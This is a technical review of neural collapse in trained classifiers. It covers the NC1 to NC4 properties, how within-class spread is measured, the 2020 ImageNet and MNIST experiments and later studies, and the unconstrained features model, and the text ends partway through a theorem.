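# Neural collapse in trained classifiers: why each class's features tend toward a point, and why they do not fully reach it

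## Background: what a classifier's features are and how their collapse is measured

Neural collapse is a pattern in how deep neural networks represent their training data. It appears when a network learning to sort inputs into classes is trained beyond the point where it classifies every training example correctly. The network's internal representations of the examples in each class draw together around their average, and the class averages move toward a symmetric arrangement in which they are all equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named this pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. In the limit, each class would occupy a single point. Real networks approach that limit, sometimes very closely, but do not reach it.

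### From an input to a label

A classifier takes an input x, say a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of C labels. In a deep network the input passes through many layers. Most of them multiply their input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then apply a simple nonlinear function. The last layer is purely linear, which gives a natural place to cut the network in two. Everything before the cut computes a function h, the feature map, which turns the input into a vector h(x) of p numbers. This vector is the feature of x. The last layer turns the feature into C scores,

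z = Wh(x) + b,

where W is a matrix with one row w_c per class and b is a vector of C constants. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

A linear layer can only divide the space of features with flat boundaries, so h must map photographs of cats and dogs to features that such boundaries can separate. Training adjusts the weights inside h as well as W and b, so the features move as training proceeds. In older methods, the features were fixed and training adjusted only the linear layer.

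Neural collapse surprised people because a network can classify correctly without the features of each class sitting close together. It could map images of cats to one wide cloud of features and images of dogs to another, with a flat boundary between them, and make no mistakes. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that for a network whose features collapse, there are others with identical decision boundaries whose features do not.

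### Loss, weight decay and the terminal phase

Training needs a number that measures how bad the scores are, and this number is the loss. The most common choice for classification is cross-entropy. It converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k) ).

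When there are two classes and the first is correct, scores of 2 and 0 give a loss of about 0.127, and scores of 4 and 0 give a loss of about 0.018. The classifier predicts the correct label both times, but the larger margin gives the lower loss, and no finite margin brings the loss to zero.

Squared-error loss is the squared distance ‖z − e_y‖² between the scores z and a target vector e_y, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. This loss can reach zero, and it penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount. Theorists like squared error because its mathematics is simpler, and several experiments on neural collapse use it for that reason.

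Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of training examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most of the experiments also add momentum, a running sum of past gradients that smooths the updates and speeds up training.

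Weight decay adds a pull toward zero. With step size η and decay strength λ, the update for a weight matrix W is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L.

With λ = 5×10⁻⁴, the value that Papyan and colleagues used on all their datasets but one, and a step size of 0.1, weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 20,000 per step, which adds up over many thousands of training steps. In plain gradient descent, adding the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss gives the same update, since the gradient of the penalty is λW. Optimizers that rescale the gradient break this equivalence, and it then matters whether the decay is applied before the rescaling (coupled weight decay) or after it (decoupled weight decay). Without the penalty, cross-entropy has no best set of weights once all labels are right, because multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger constant keeps lowering the loss toward zero. The penalty grows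 with the weights, so a best set can exist when it is added.

The training error is the number of training examples that the network labels wrongly. It can reach zero while the loss is still well above zero, as in the two-class example above. The terminal phase is the part of training after the error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues date its start from the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They set the thresholds below 100% because some of these datasets contain wrongly labelled images, which can prevent a network from fitting every example. During the terminal phase, the labels the network predicts for the training set hardly change, and the loss keeps falling because the scores that determine those labels change.

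### The features of one class: a finite set or a whole population

The class-conditional feature distribution is the distribution of h's outputs over all inputs of one class. It can be interpreted in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Over the training set, the feature distribution of class c is a finite collection of points, the features of the n_c training examples of that class, each with weight 1/n_c. Over the population, it is the distribution of h(X) when X is a random input from class c, including images nobody has collected. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) makes the same distinction for the loss. The population risk averages the loss over the whole distribution of inputs, and the empirical risk averages it over the training examples. Training uses the empirical risk as a stand-in for the population risk.

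Exact collapse on the training set requires h to take the same value at the class's n_c training inputs. This gives a finite list of equations, which a network with millions of weights may be flexible enough to satisfy. Exact collapse on the population is a stronger condition, because h must be constant across essentially every possible input of the class.

Hui and colleagues define collapse separately for training and test data. Train-collapse means that, as the number of training steps goes to infinity, the feature of every training example converges to a point belonging to its class. Weak test-collapse means that the features of new inputs also converge to one of those C points, though perhaps to the wrong one. Strong test-collapse means that the feature of each new input converges to the point of the class that is most probable given that input. Both test definitions must hold for every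 training set size. This makes the strong version nearly absurd, because the features of a network trained on ten examples would have to contain the best possible classifier. The weak version avoids that problem, but it still requires a network to map a continuous distribution of inputs to a few points, which they consider unlikely for standard networks.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) measures a class's spread over the population by its within-class variance, the expected squared distance of h(X) from its mean, with X drawn from class c. The paper first divides all features by the length of the longest feature that any input can produce, so that shrinking all the features does not lower the variance. The training-set version replaces expectations with averages over the n_c examples. The paper proves a bound on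 the difference between the two variances that depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. A small variance on the training set is therefore evidence of a small variance over the population, but the strength of that evidence depends on the network.

### The four properties

Write μ_c for the class mean, the average feature of the training examples of class c, and μ_G for the global mean, the average of the class means when all classes have equally many examples. The centered class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. Two matrices describe the spread. The within-class covariance averages over all training examples, and the between-class covariance averages over the C classes:

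Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average of m_c m_cᵀ

Adding them gives the total covariance Σ_T of the features around the global mean. Papyan and colleagues state neural collapse as four limits, where the arrow means convergence as training goes on:

- NC1, variability collapse. The features of each class gather at their class mean: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex frame. The centered means become equally long, ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(C−1).
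- NC3, self-duality. The classifier's weights line up with the class means: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where M is the matrix with columns m_1 to m_C and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- NC4, nearest class mean. Choosing the class with the highest score comes to the same thing as choosing the class whose mean lies closest to h(x).

The simplex frame (in full, simplex equiangular tight frame) in NC2 has an explicit formula. Up to rotation and overall scale, the centered means are the columns of

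M* = √(C/(C−1)) · (I − (1/C)11ᵀ),

where I is the C×C identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the C×C matrix of ones. For three classes the first column is √(3/2)·(2/3, −1/3, −1/3), a vector of length 1, and its inner product with either of the other columns is −1/2. Three class means therefore sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart as seen from its center. Four form a regular tetrahedron. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and for a thousand classes the means are very nearly at right angles.

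The value −1/(C−1) is the lowest cosine that C vectors can have if every pair is separated by the same angle. If each vector has length 1 and every pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)q. Centered class means add up to zero, so for them this squared length is zero and q = −1/(C−1). A lower q would make the squared length negative, which is impossible.

Papyan and colleagues prove that exact versions of NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4. The argument is short for squared-error loss. For fixed features, an older theorem gives the linear layer's loss-minimizing weights as W = (1/C)MᵀΣ_T†, where † marks the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that don't have one. If Σ_W = 0, then Σ_T = Σ_B = (1/C)MMᵀ, and the formula reduces to W = M†. For a simplex frame, M† is a rescaled copy of Mᵀ, which is NC3. The scores then rank the classes by the inner product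 of m_c with h(x) − μ_G. Since all the m_c have the same length, the class with the largest inner product is the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

In practice, NC4 is less informative than the other three properties. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that it held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the others had emerged. NC1 is the property most directly related to whether a class's features end at a point, and most of the difficulty in measuring collapse comes from measuring NC1.

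### Three measures of the spread

Σ_W alone is a poor measure of collapse, because dividing all features by √2 halves it without changing their relative arrangement. Useful measures compare the spread within classes with the distance between them.

The standard one is the NC1 metric, which Papyan and colleagues took from multivariate statistics, where the same trace serves to predict misclassification:

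Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C.

Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The C centered means add up to zero, so they span at most C−1 dimensions. Features often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, in which case Σ_B is zero in most directions and has no ordinary inverse. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in the rest. The metric is therefore a noise-to-signal ratio. It divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each direction that separates classes, adds up the results and divides by C.

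The trace ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), is simpler. It is the average squared distance of features from their class mean, divided by the average squared length of the centered class means. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, describe it as an approximation to the NC1 metric in which all directions of feature space count equally. They chose it because they needed a value for every layer after every epoch, and calculating the pseudoinverse that often required too much computation.

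The spread-to-mean ratio is computed for one class at a time and compares distances rather than squared distances. It is the square root of the average squared distance of the class's features from their mean, divided by ‖m_c‖. A value of 0.1 means that a typical feature is a tenth as far from its class mean as that mean is from the center. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar ratio, the average distance of features from their class mean divided by their average distance from the global mean.

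These measures can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each feature is its class mean plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in both coordinates. The global mean is the origin, Σ_B has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and Σ_W is 0.01 times the identity matrix.

The trace ratio is (0.01 + 0.01)/1 = 0.02, and the spread-to-mean ratio is √0.02, or about 0.14. The pseudoinverse of Σ_B is Σ_B itself, so the product Σ_W Σ_B† includes only the noise in the first coordinate. Its trace is 0.01, and dividing by the number of classes, C = 2, gives an NC1 metric of 0.005. This is a quarter of the trace ratio because leaving out the second coordinate's noise and dividing by C each halve the result.

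Changing the example pulls the measures further apart:

| Measure | Original example | Noise halved to 0.05 | Same noise (0.1) in 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 metric | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| Trace ratio | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Spread-to-mean ratio | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Halving the noise divides the NC1 metric and the trace ratio by four but the spread-to-mean ratio only by two. The last column adds 98 coordinates that contain only noise. The trace ratio now indicates no collapse at all, because a typical feature is as far from its class mean as the mean is from the origin. The NC1 metric is unchanged, correctly reflecting that a linear layer that reads only the first coordinate classifies exactly as well as before. But the features of a class are clearly not at a point, and only the other two measures show this.

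This happens in trained networks too. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet and split the within-class spread into two parts. The part inside the span of the class means fell steadily during training, while the part outside it kept growing. They conclude that Σ_W → 0 may not occur in real networks, even when the NC1 metric is low.

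Xu and Liu show that the NC1 metric can change when an invertible linear map is applied to the features, although a linear layer could undo the map and classify exactly as before. In the two-class example, adding each feature's second coordinate to its first leaves both means in place but doubles the metric to 0.01. The pseudoinverse is also sensitive to small eigenvalues. In Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B was only about 0.002, and dividing by such small numbers can inflate the result. Software usually treats eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero, so a published value may partly depend on the cut-off.

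### Collapse as a matter of degree

No experiment has measured exactly zero on any of these metrics. Zhao and colleagues state that, with finite training and a shrinking step size, the metrics level off at small positive values, and that there is no rigorous threshold below which a network counts as collapsed.

The values can still get very small. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, using squared-error loss, and recorded the NC1 metric before training and in the terminal phase. It fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred classes. The lower value on CIFAR-100 is not good evidence that the harder task produces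 tighter classes, because the CIFAR-100 network had 500 training images per class while the CIFAR-10 network had 5,000, and the metric itself depends on the number of classes. The 2020 measurements range from about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST to above 1 on ImageNet, according to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026).

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found a kind of within-class variability that rises while the NC1 metric falls. They split each class's training examples into two random halves, computed the correlations between the units of the last hidden layer in each half, and compared the two patterns. On MNIST, the difference between the halves grew to 81 times its starting value. This is compatible with a falling NC1 because correlations do not depend on the size of the fluctuations, so the remaining spread can be tiny and still have a structure that varies from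 sample to sample.

The same name can refer to different formulas in different papers, so numbers should be compared with care. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, uses "NC1" for the trace ratio and counts a network as collapsed when the ratio falls below 0.01, or below 0.05 for shallow networks and certain activation functions. The two-class example has a trace ratio of 0.02, so it would not count as collapsed under the 0.01 cut-off, but it would if someone applied that cut-off to its NC1 metric of 0.005.

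There is also no general factor for converting the trace ratio to the NC1 metric. If the class means form a perfect simplex frame and the noise is equally strong in all p feature coordinates, the NC1 metric equals the trace ratio multiplied by (C−1)²/(Cp). That factor is about 1/63 for 10 classes and 512 features, and about 1/2 for 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. Real noise is not equally strong in all directions, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

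Metrics for different properties also have different scales. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 reached values ten times smaller. They therefore judge each metric against its own range, from its value at initialization (no collapse) to its lowest value in any of their runs (the strongest collapse they could produce).

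## The 2020 experiment and its successors: from MNIST to ImageNet

The original evidence for neural collapse came from Papyan and colleagues, who trained 480 networks to classify images and followed their last-layer features until long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training set. The spread within classes fell on every dataset they tried, but the classes shrank almost to points on handwritten digits and stayed wide on ImageNet.

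### Design

The seven datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grayscale images of clothing), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. To give every class in a dataset the same number of training images, Papyan and colleagues cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600, which is about half of ImageNet's images.

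They trained three kinds of network on each dataset. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output, and DenseNet feeds each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. They chose the depth by trial and error to suit the dataset, using an 18-layer ResNet for MNIST and a 152-layer one for ImageNet.

Two choices removed sources of variation within a class. Training used no data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the images each time the network processes them, and no dropout, which switches off random units. Each class was therefore the same finite set of images in every epoch.

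Papyan and colleagues trained the networks to minimize cross-entropy, using SGD with momentum 0.9. They used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and 350 epochs, or 10⁻⁴ and 300 epochs for ImageNet, and cut the step size by a factor of ten twice during training. They tried 25 initial step sizes for each network on the six smaller datasets and 10 for each ImageNet network. With three architectures per dataset, this made 6×3×25 + 3×10 = 480 runs. For each pairing of dataset and architecture, they kept the run with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so the published curves describe 21 networks.

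### What the measurements showed

At selected epochs, Papyan and colleagues passed all the training images through the network and computed the class means and the two covariance matrices.

They tracked the approach to a simplex frame (NC2) with three numbers. The first was the standard deviation of the lengths ‖m_c‖ divided by their average, which is zero when all the centered means are equally long. The second was the standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of means, which is zero when all the angles are equal. The third was the average distance of those cosines from −1/(C−1). All three fell during training, as did the same numbers for the rows of the weight matrix W. The squared distance between W and the matrix of class means, with each matrix scaled to norm 1, also fell (NC3).

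For NC4, they counted how often the network's answer on test images differed from the class with the nearest mean, using class means computed from the training images. The disagreement tended toward zero.

The NC1 metric kept falling well after the terminal phase began. This is the most important result because the network could already label the training examples correctly without moving their features any closer together.

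### Why the four properties come together

The earlier proof that exact versions of NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 relies on a formula for the best linear layer under squared-error loss. Papyan and colleagues trained their networks with cross-entropy, which has no such formula, so they give a second proof that starts from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues.

That theorem concerns a linear layer trained by gradient descent on fixed features, with classes that flat boundaries can separate. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches the max-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights for which every example of every class c satisfies

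⟨w_c − w_c′, h⟩ ≥ 1 for every other class c′,

so that the correct score beats each of the others by at least 1.

Under exact collapse, all examples of a class have the same feature and so impose the same conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with nine wrong classes, so its 450,000 conditions reduce to 90. Any part of w_c that is perpendicular to all the centered class means makes the weights larger without helping meet these conditions, so the solution with the smallest weights has no such part.

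Averaging the 90 conditions gives one weaker condition. The smallest weights that meet it are proportional to the class means, and because the simplex frame is symmetric, these weights also meet all 90 original conditions. They are therefore the max-margin solution, which gives NC3. For example, with two classes whose means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the solution is w_1 = (½, 0) and w_2 = (−½, 0). NC4 then follows as it does for squared error.

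Another theorem in the same paper explains why the class means form a simplex frame. Suppose each feature is its class mean plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and each class mean has length at most 1. When σ is small, almost all errors come from the closest pairs of means. If two means are a distance d apart, the probability that noise carries a feature past the midpoint between them falls roughly like exp(−d²/(8σ²)). The best arrangement therefore makes the smallest distance as large as possible. In a simplex frame of unit vectors, every pair has d² = 2C/(C−1), so the probability falls roughly like exp(−C/(4(C−1)σ²)). Papyan and colleagues prove that this exponent is the best possible and that only simplex frames achieve it.

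All these results assume that the spread within classes is already zero or nearly zero. They explain what the means and the linear layer should do in that case, but not why the spread shrinks or how closely NC3 and NC4 should hold in a network that still has some spread.

### Accuracy and robustness after zero error

Training past zero error could be expected to harm performance on new images, since the network has nothing left to correct on the old ones. Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch:

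| Dataset | VGG (%) | ResNet (%) | DenseNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
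| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points and a mean gain of 0.50. The exceptions were DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet lost 2.66 points.

This is fairly weak evidence that collapse improves accuracy. The gains are mostly small, and each network was chosen for its test error in the last epoch, which biases the comparison toward that epoch. Some of the gain may also come from the scheduled cuts in step size, if a network reached zero error before the last cut. The table does show that training well into the terminal phase usually did little harm on these datasets.

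Robustness to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to change the network's answer, also improved. For each of the 21 networks, Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images, used DeepFool to estimate the smallest change that would switch the predicted class, and divided the size of that change by the size of the image. Between the first epoch with zero error and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. Since the mean is almost ten times the median, a few networks must have gained far more than the rest. Most of the improvement in robustness over training came in the terminal phase. As with accuracy, robustness and collapse rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other.

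### How wide the classes stay on ImageNet

According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, the 2020 curves show the NC1 metric staying above 1 on ImageNet. This means that, in an average direction, features vary more within classes than the class means vary between classes. That seems odd for a network that labels 99.6% of its training images correctly.

The number of classes explains how it can. Take the ideal case in which the class means form a perfect simplex frame with vectors of length 1 and the noise is equally strong in all the C−1 directions that separate them. The noise variance in each direction is then NC1·C/(C−1)², and the boundary between two classes lies at a distance of √(C/(2(C−1))) from either mean. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation of the noise gives

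√((C−1)/(2·NC1)).

If the NC1 metric is 1, the boundary is only 2.1 standard deviations from a class mean with 10 classes, and the network would make many mistakes, but it is 22 standard deviations away with 1,000 classes. A thousand class means can differ in so many directions that a feature can be as far from its own mean as that mean is from the center and still be far from every other class. Real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the true margins are probably smaller, but the example shows why a network can reach near-perfect training accuracy even when features spread widely around their class means.

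With the same formula, at MNIST's NC1 metric of about 10⁻⁴, the boundary between two classes would be about 212 standard deviations away. By this measure, MNIST classes are about ten times tighter than ImageNet classes, although the NC1 metric differs by a factor of 10,000.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity* also compares the datasets using a version of the spread-to-mean ratio, averaged over classes. (It swaps the first two labels and calls variability collapse NC2, but this report keeps the 2020 numbering.) An 18-layer ResNet trained on MNIST with the ImageNet training recipe had an average ratio of 7.5×10⁻⁴. The ImageNet ratio was 0.3285, about 440 times as large. The distance from a typical feature to its class mean was thus less than a thousandth of the mean's length on MNIST and about a third on ImageNet.

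The paper credits the ImageNet figure of 0.3285 to Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, which plots the variance of each class's features but does not print this ratio. The two papers share three authors, so the number may come from the same network. The ratio also uses the length of the class mean μ_c rather than that of the centered mean m_c. Averaged over classes, the squared length of μ_c exceeds that of m_c by the squared length of the global mean. If the global mean is far from zero, as it usually is when features cannot be negative, 0.3285 understates how wide the classes are compared with the distances between them.

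### Difficulty, number of classes and examples per class

ImageNet's images are more complex than MNIST's, and it has a hundred times as many classes. In the 2020 experiment, each ImageNet class had 600 training images, compared with 5,000 for each MNIST class. The ImageNet networks were also deeper and were trained for fewer epochs with a fifth of the weight decay.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used the same six-layer network design for all four datasets, which removes some of these differences. Each hidden layer had 4,096 units. They trained the networks for 300 epochs with a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ and averaged the results over ten random starting points. The last column of the table below is calculated from their final values using the formula above, which assumes the ideal case of a perfect simplex frame and equal noise.

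| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | NC1 before training | NC1 in terminal phase | Standard deviations from mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5,000 | 1.25 | 0.004 | 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 2.85 | 0.002 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 195 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same number of classes and of images per class, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of image difficulty. The NC1 metric on CIFAR-10 started 17 times as high as on MNIST and ended 8.5 times as high, so training reduced it by a larger factor on CIFAR-10 (about 630) than on MNIST (about 310). More complex images begin with more spread relative to the differences between classes, and in this experiment some of that disadvantage remained after training.

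However, a network's test accuracy on a dataset does not reliably indicate how tightly it can compress the training images in each class. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, and the best network in the 2020 experiment reached 94.35% test accuracy on it, against 99.71% on MNIST. Yet Fashion-MNIST's classes ended up tighter, with only slightly more images in each.

If the class means stay the same number of standard deviations from the decision boundaries, the NC1 metric is proportional to C−1, where C is the number of classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 then multiplies the metric by 111, even though the classes separate just as cleanly. This could account for about half of the four orders of magnitude between MNIST and ImageNet. It cannot account for the low value on CIFAR-100, where the metric was 26 times lower than on CIFAR-10 even though the additional classes should have raised it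 by a factor of 11.

A likelier reason for the CIFAR-100 result is the smaller number of images per class, but this remains a guess because Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not vary the sample size within a dataset. A small number of images per class is not enough by itself, since ImageNet's classes stayed wide with 600 images each, close to the CIFAR-100 figure. The ImageNet network was also trained on 600,000 images, twelve times as many as in either CIFAR dataset.

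*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity* attributes the wide ImageNet classes to the difficulty of the task and to two modern training practices, early stopping and data augmentation. These practices may well matter for the paper's own ImageNet networks, but they cannot explain the 2020 result, because Papyan and colleagues used no augmentation and trained for a fixed number of epochs.

Classes can also stay wide when there are very few of them. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked an estimate of the NC1 metric on four tasks with two or three classes each. A 50-layer ResNet learned to tell water birds from land birds in Waterbirds and to recognize hair color in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. BERT, a language model, learned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another in MultiNLI.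 None of the four tasks showed strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and the metric had still not approached zero after more than three times as many. Three runs per task gave similar results. These networks may have needed even more training to collapse.

None of these experiments changes one factor at a time between MNIST and ImageNet. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on subsets of ImageNet, first varying the number of classes while keeping the number of images per class fixed, and then the reverse.

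### Easy and hard classes within ImageNet

An average over a thousand classes also hides large differences between them. Cui and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on the full ImageNet training set, which has nearly equal numbers of images in each class. It reached 77.8% accuracy on the validation images, compared with 64.45% for the deeper ResNet from 2020, which was trained on half as many images without augmentation. But its accuracy was 100% on ostriches and 16% on the class "screen". Average accuracy was 93.1% for the most accurate third of the classes, 81.1% for the middle third and 59.4% for the least accurate third.

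The classes with low accuracy also had more widely spread features, so distance from collapse varies by class. The linear layer does not appear to be the cause. Its weight vectors had nearly the same length for all classes, as neural collapse predicts. The angles between them were unequal, but the vectors of low-accuracy classes tended to have larger angles to the others, which should have made those classes easier to separate. (*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity* mistakenly reports the opposite.) Cui and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes the weight vectors of two easily confused classes apart, while the features of their images stay mixed.

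Two tests support the idea that the large differences in accuracy between classes come from the features. The first replaced the linear layer with a rule that gave each image the most common label among its 20 nearest neighbors in the training set. The second used networks whose last layer was fixed from the start as a perfect simplex frame. The differences remained large in both tests. Imposing the ideal geometry on the last layer was not enough to make the features of the hard classes match it.

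The images partly explain why some classes are harder than others. Easy classes such as ostrich, macaw and trilobite usually appear in simple scenes. "Velvet", a hard class, includes bags, clothes for people and clothes for pets, as Cui and colleagues point out, and many of those pictures could equally belong to another class. Keyboards and monitors often appear in the same photograph, but ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. When Cui and colleagues used a relabelled validation set that allows several correct answers per image, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. Exact collapse would require the network to place the feature of a photograph showing both a keyboard and a monitor at one class mean or the other, even though the picture's content does not determine which. A network can do this for its training images only by relying on incidental details of each one.

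The gap in spread between easy and hard classes may grow during training. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity*, it widened steadily as a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet from scratch. The paper plots absolute spread, so some of the widening could come from features growing longer overall.

The same paper then tested a direct way to reduce the spread, a penalty for pairs of features in the same class that lie far apart. One version allowed a squared distance of up to twice the average squared deviation from the class mean before the penalty became strong. Another set that allowance to zero, which pulls every class toward a single point. Both versions improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer ResNet, but the one that left room for some spread helped more. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 71.6% with the zero allowance and to 72.3% with the larger one. On the hardest third of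 the classes, the gains were 0.9 and 2.1 points, respectively.

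## An idealized model in which every class ends as a single point

The proofs in the 2020 paper assume that the spread within each class is already zero or close to it. To explain why training shrinks the spread, theorists have mostly worked with a simplified problem that leaves out almost the whole network. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), by Dustin Mixon, Hans Parshall and Jianzong Pi, introduced this problem, called the unconstrained features model. The optimizer adjusts each training example's feature directly, as a free vector, instead of adjusting a feature map h. It also adjusts the weights W and constants b of the last layer.

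The justification for this drastic simplification is that modern networks have enough weights to produce almost any set of features for their training examples. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies the closely related layer-peeled model, which caps the total squared size of the features and of W. Most later versions of the unconstrained features model add a penalty instead.

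### Why points are optimal

Suppose the objective is the average loss, plus λ_H/2 times the average squared length of the features, plus some penalty on W. Hold W and b fixed and look at one class, with features h_1, …, h_n and mean h̄.

The scores Wh + b are a linear function of h plus a constant, and both cross-entropy and squared error are convex functions of the scores. The loss ℓ is therefore convex in h, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality):

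ℓ(h̄) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_i).

Moving all n features to h̄ therefore cannot raise the loss. It does lower the penalty, because the average squared length has two parts:

(1/n) Σ ‖h_i‖² = ‖h̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖h_i − h̄‖².

The last term is the spread of the class. The move removes it, and this class's part of the objective falls by at least λ_H/2 times the spread. An arrangement with any spread left therefore cannot be optimal, for any positive λ_H and any W.

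The size of λ_H does affect how much merging features lowers the objective. Two features at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have an average squared length of 1.01, and their mean has a squared length of 1. With λ_H = 0.01, merging them reduces the penalty by 0.00005, in addition to any reduction in the loss. If they were half as far apart, merging them would reduce the penalty by a quarter as much. The optimum is exactly a point, but the pull toward it becomes very weak as the features get close together.

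Without a penalty on the features (λ_H = 0), the argument no longer rules out spread. An 18-layer ResNet typically has 512 features, and with ten classes W has ten rows, so a feature can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Spread in those directions does not change the objective. If only W is penalized, the objective has no minimum, because dividing W by ten and multiplying the features by ten leaves every score unchanged and cuts the penalty on W by a factor of 100.

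The original 2020 model used squared error with no penalty, and only some of its global minima are collapsed. Mixon and colleagues saw collapse when they started gradient descent close to the origin, but Tirer and Bruna (2022) note in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* that randomly initialized gradient descent on this objective typically ends at a minimum without collapse.

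The averaging argument treats each class separately, so it works for classes of any size. But the positions of the points depend on class sizes. Fang and colleagues proved that every solution of the layer-peeled model is a simplex frame when the classes are balanced. For imbalanced classes, they used the model to predict a different pattern, Minority Collapse, which limits accuracy on the rare classes. They then confirmed this pattern in trained networks.

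### Where the points lie under squared error

With squared error it is possible to calculate the optimum exactly, as Tirer and Bruna did for a last layer without the constants b. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) restate the theorem in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* with the penalties scaled so that the answer does not depend on the number of classes or examples. For C classes with n examples each, the objective is

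(1/(2Cn)) Σ ‖Wh_{k,i} − e_k‖² + (λ_W/(2C)) ‖W‖² + (λ_H/(2Cn)) Σ ‖h_{k,i}‖²,

where both sums run over every example i of every class k. Define c = √(λ_H λ_W), and suppose that c is at most 1 and that features have at least C dimensions. Then every global minimum has these properties:

- All features of class k equal a single vector h_k.
- The vectors of different classes are orthogonal.
- Each has squared length (1−c)√(λ_W/λ_H).
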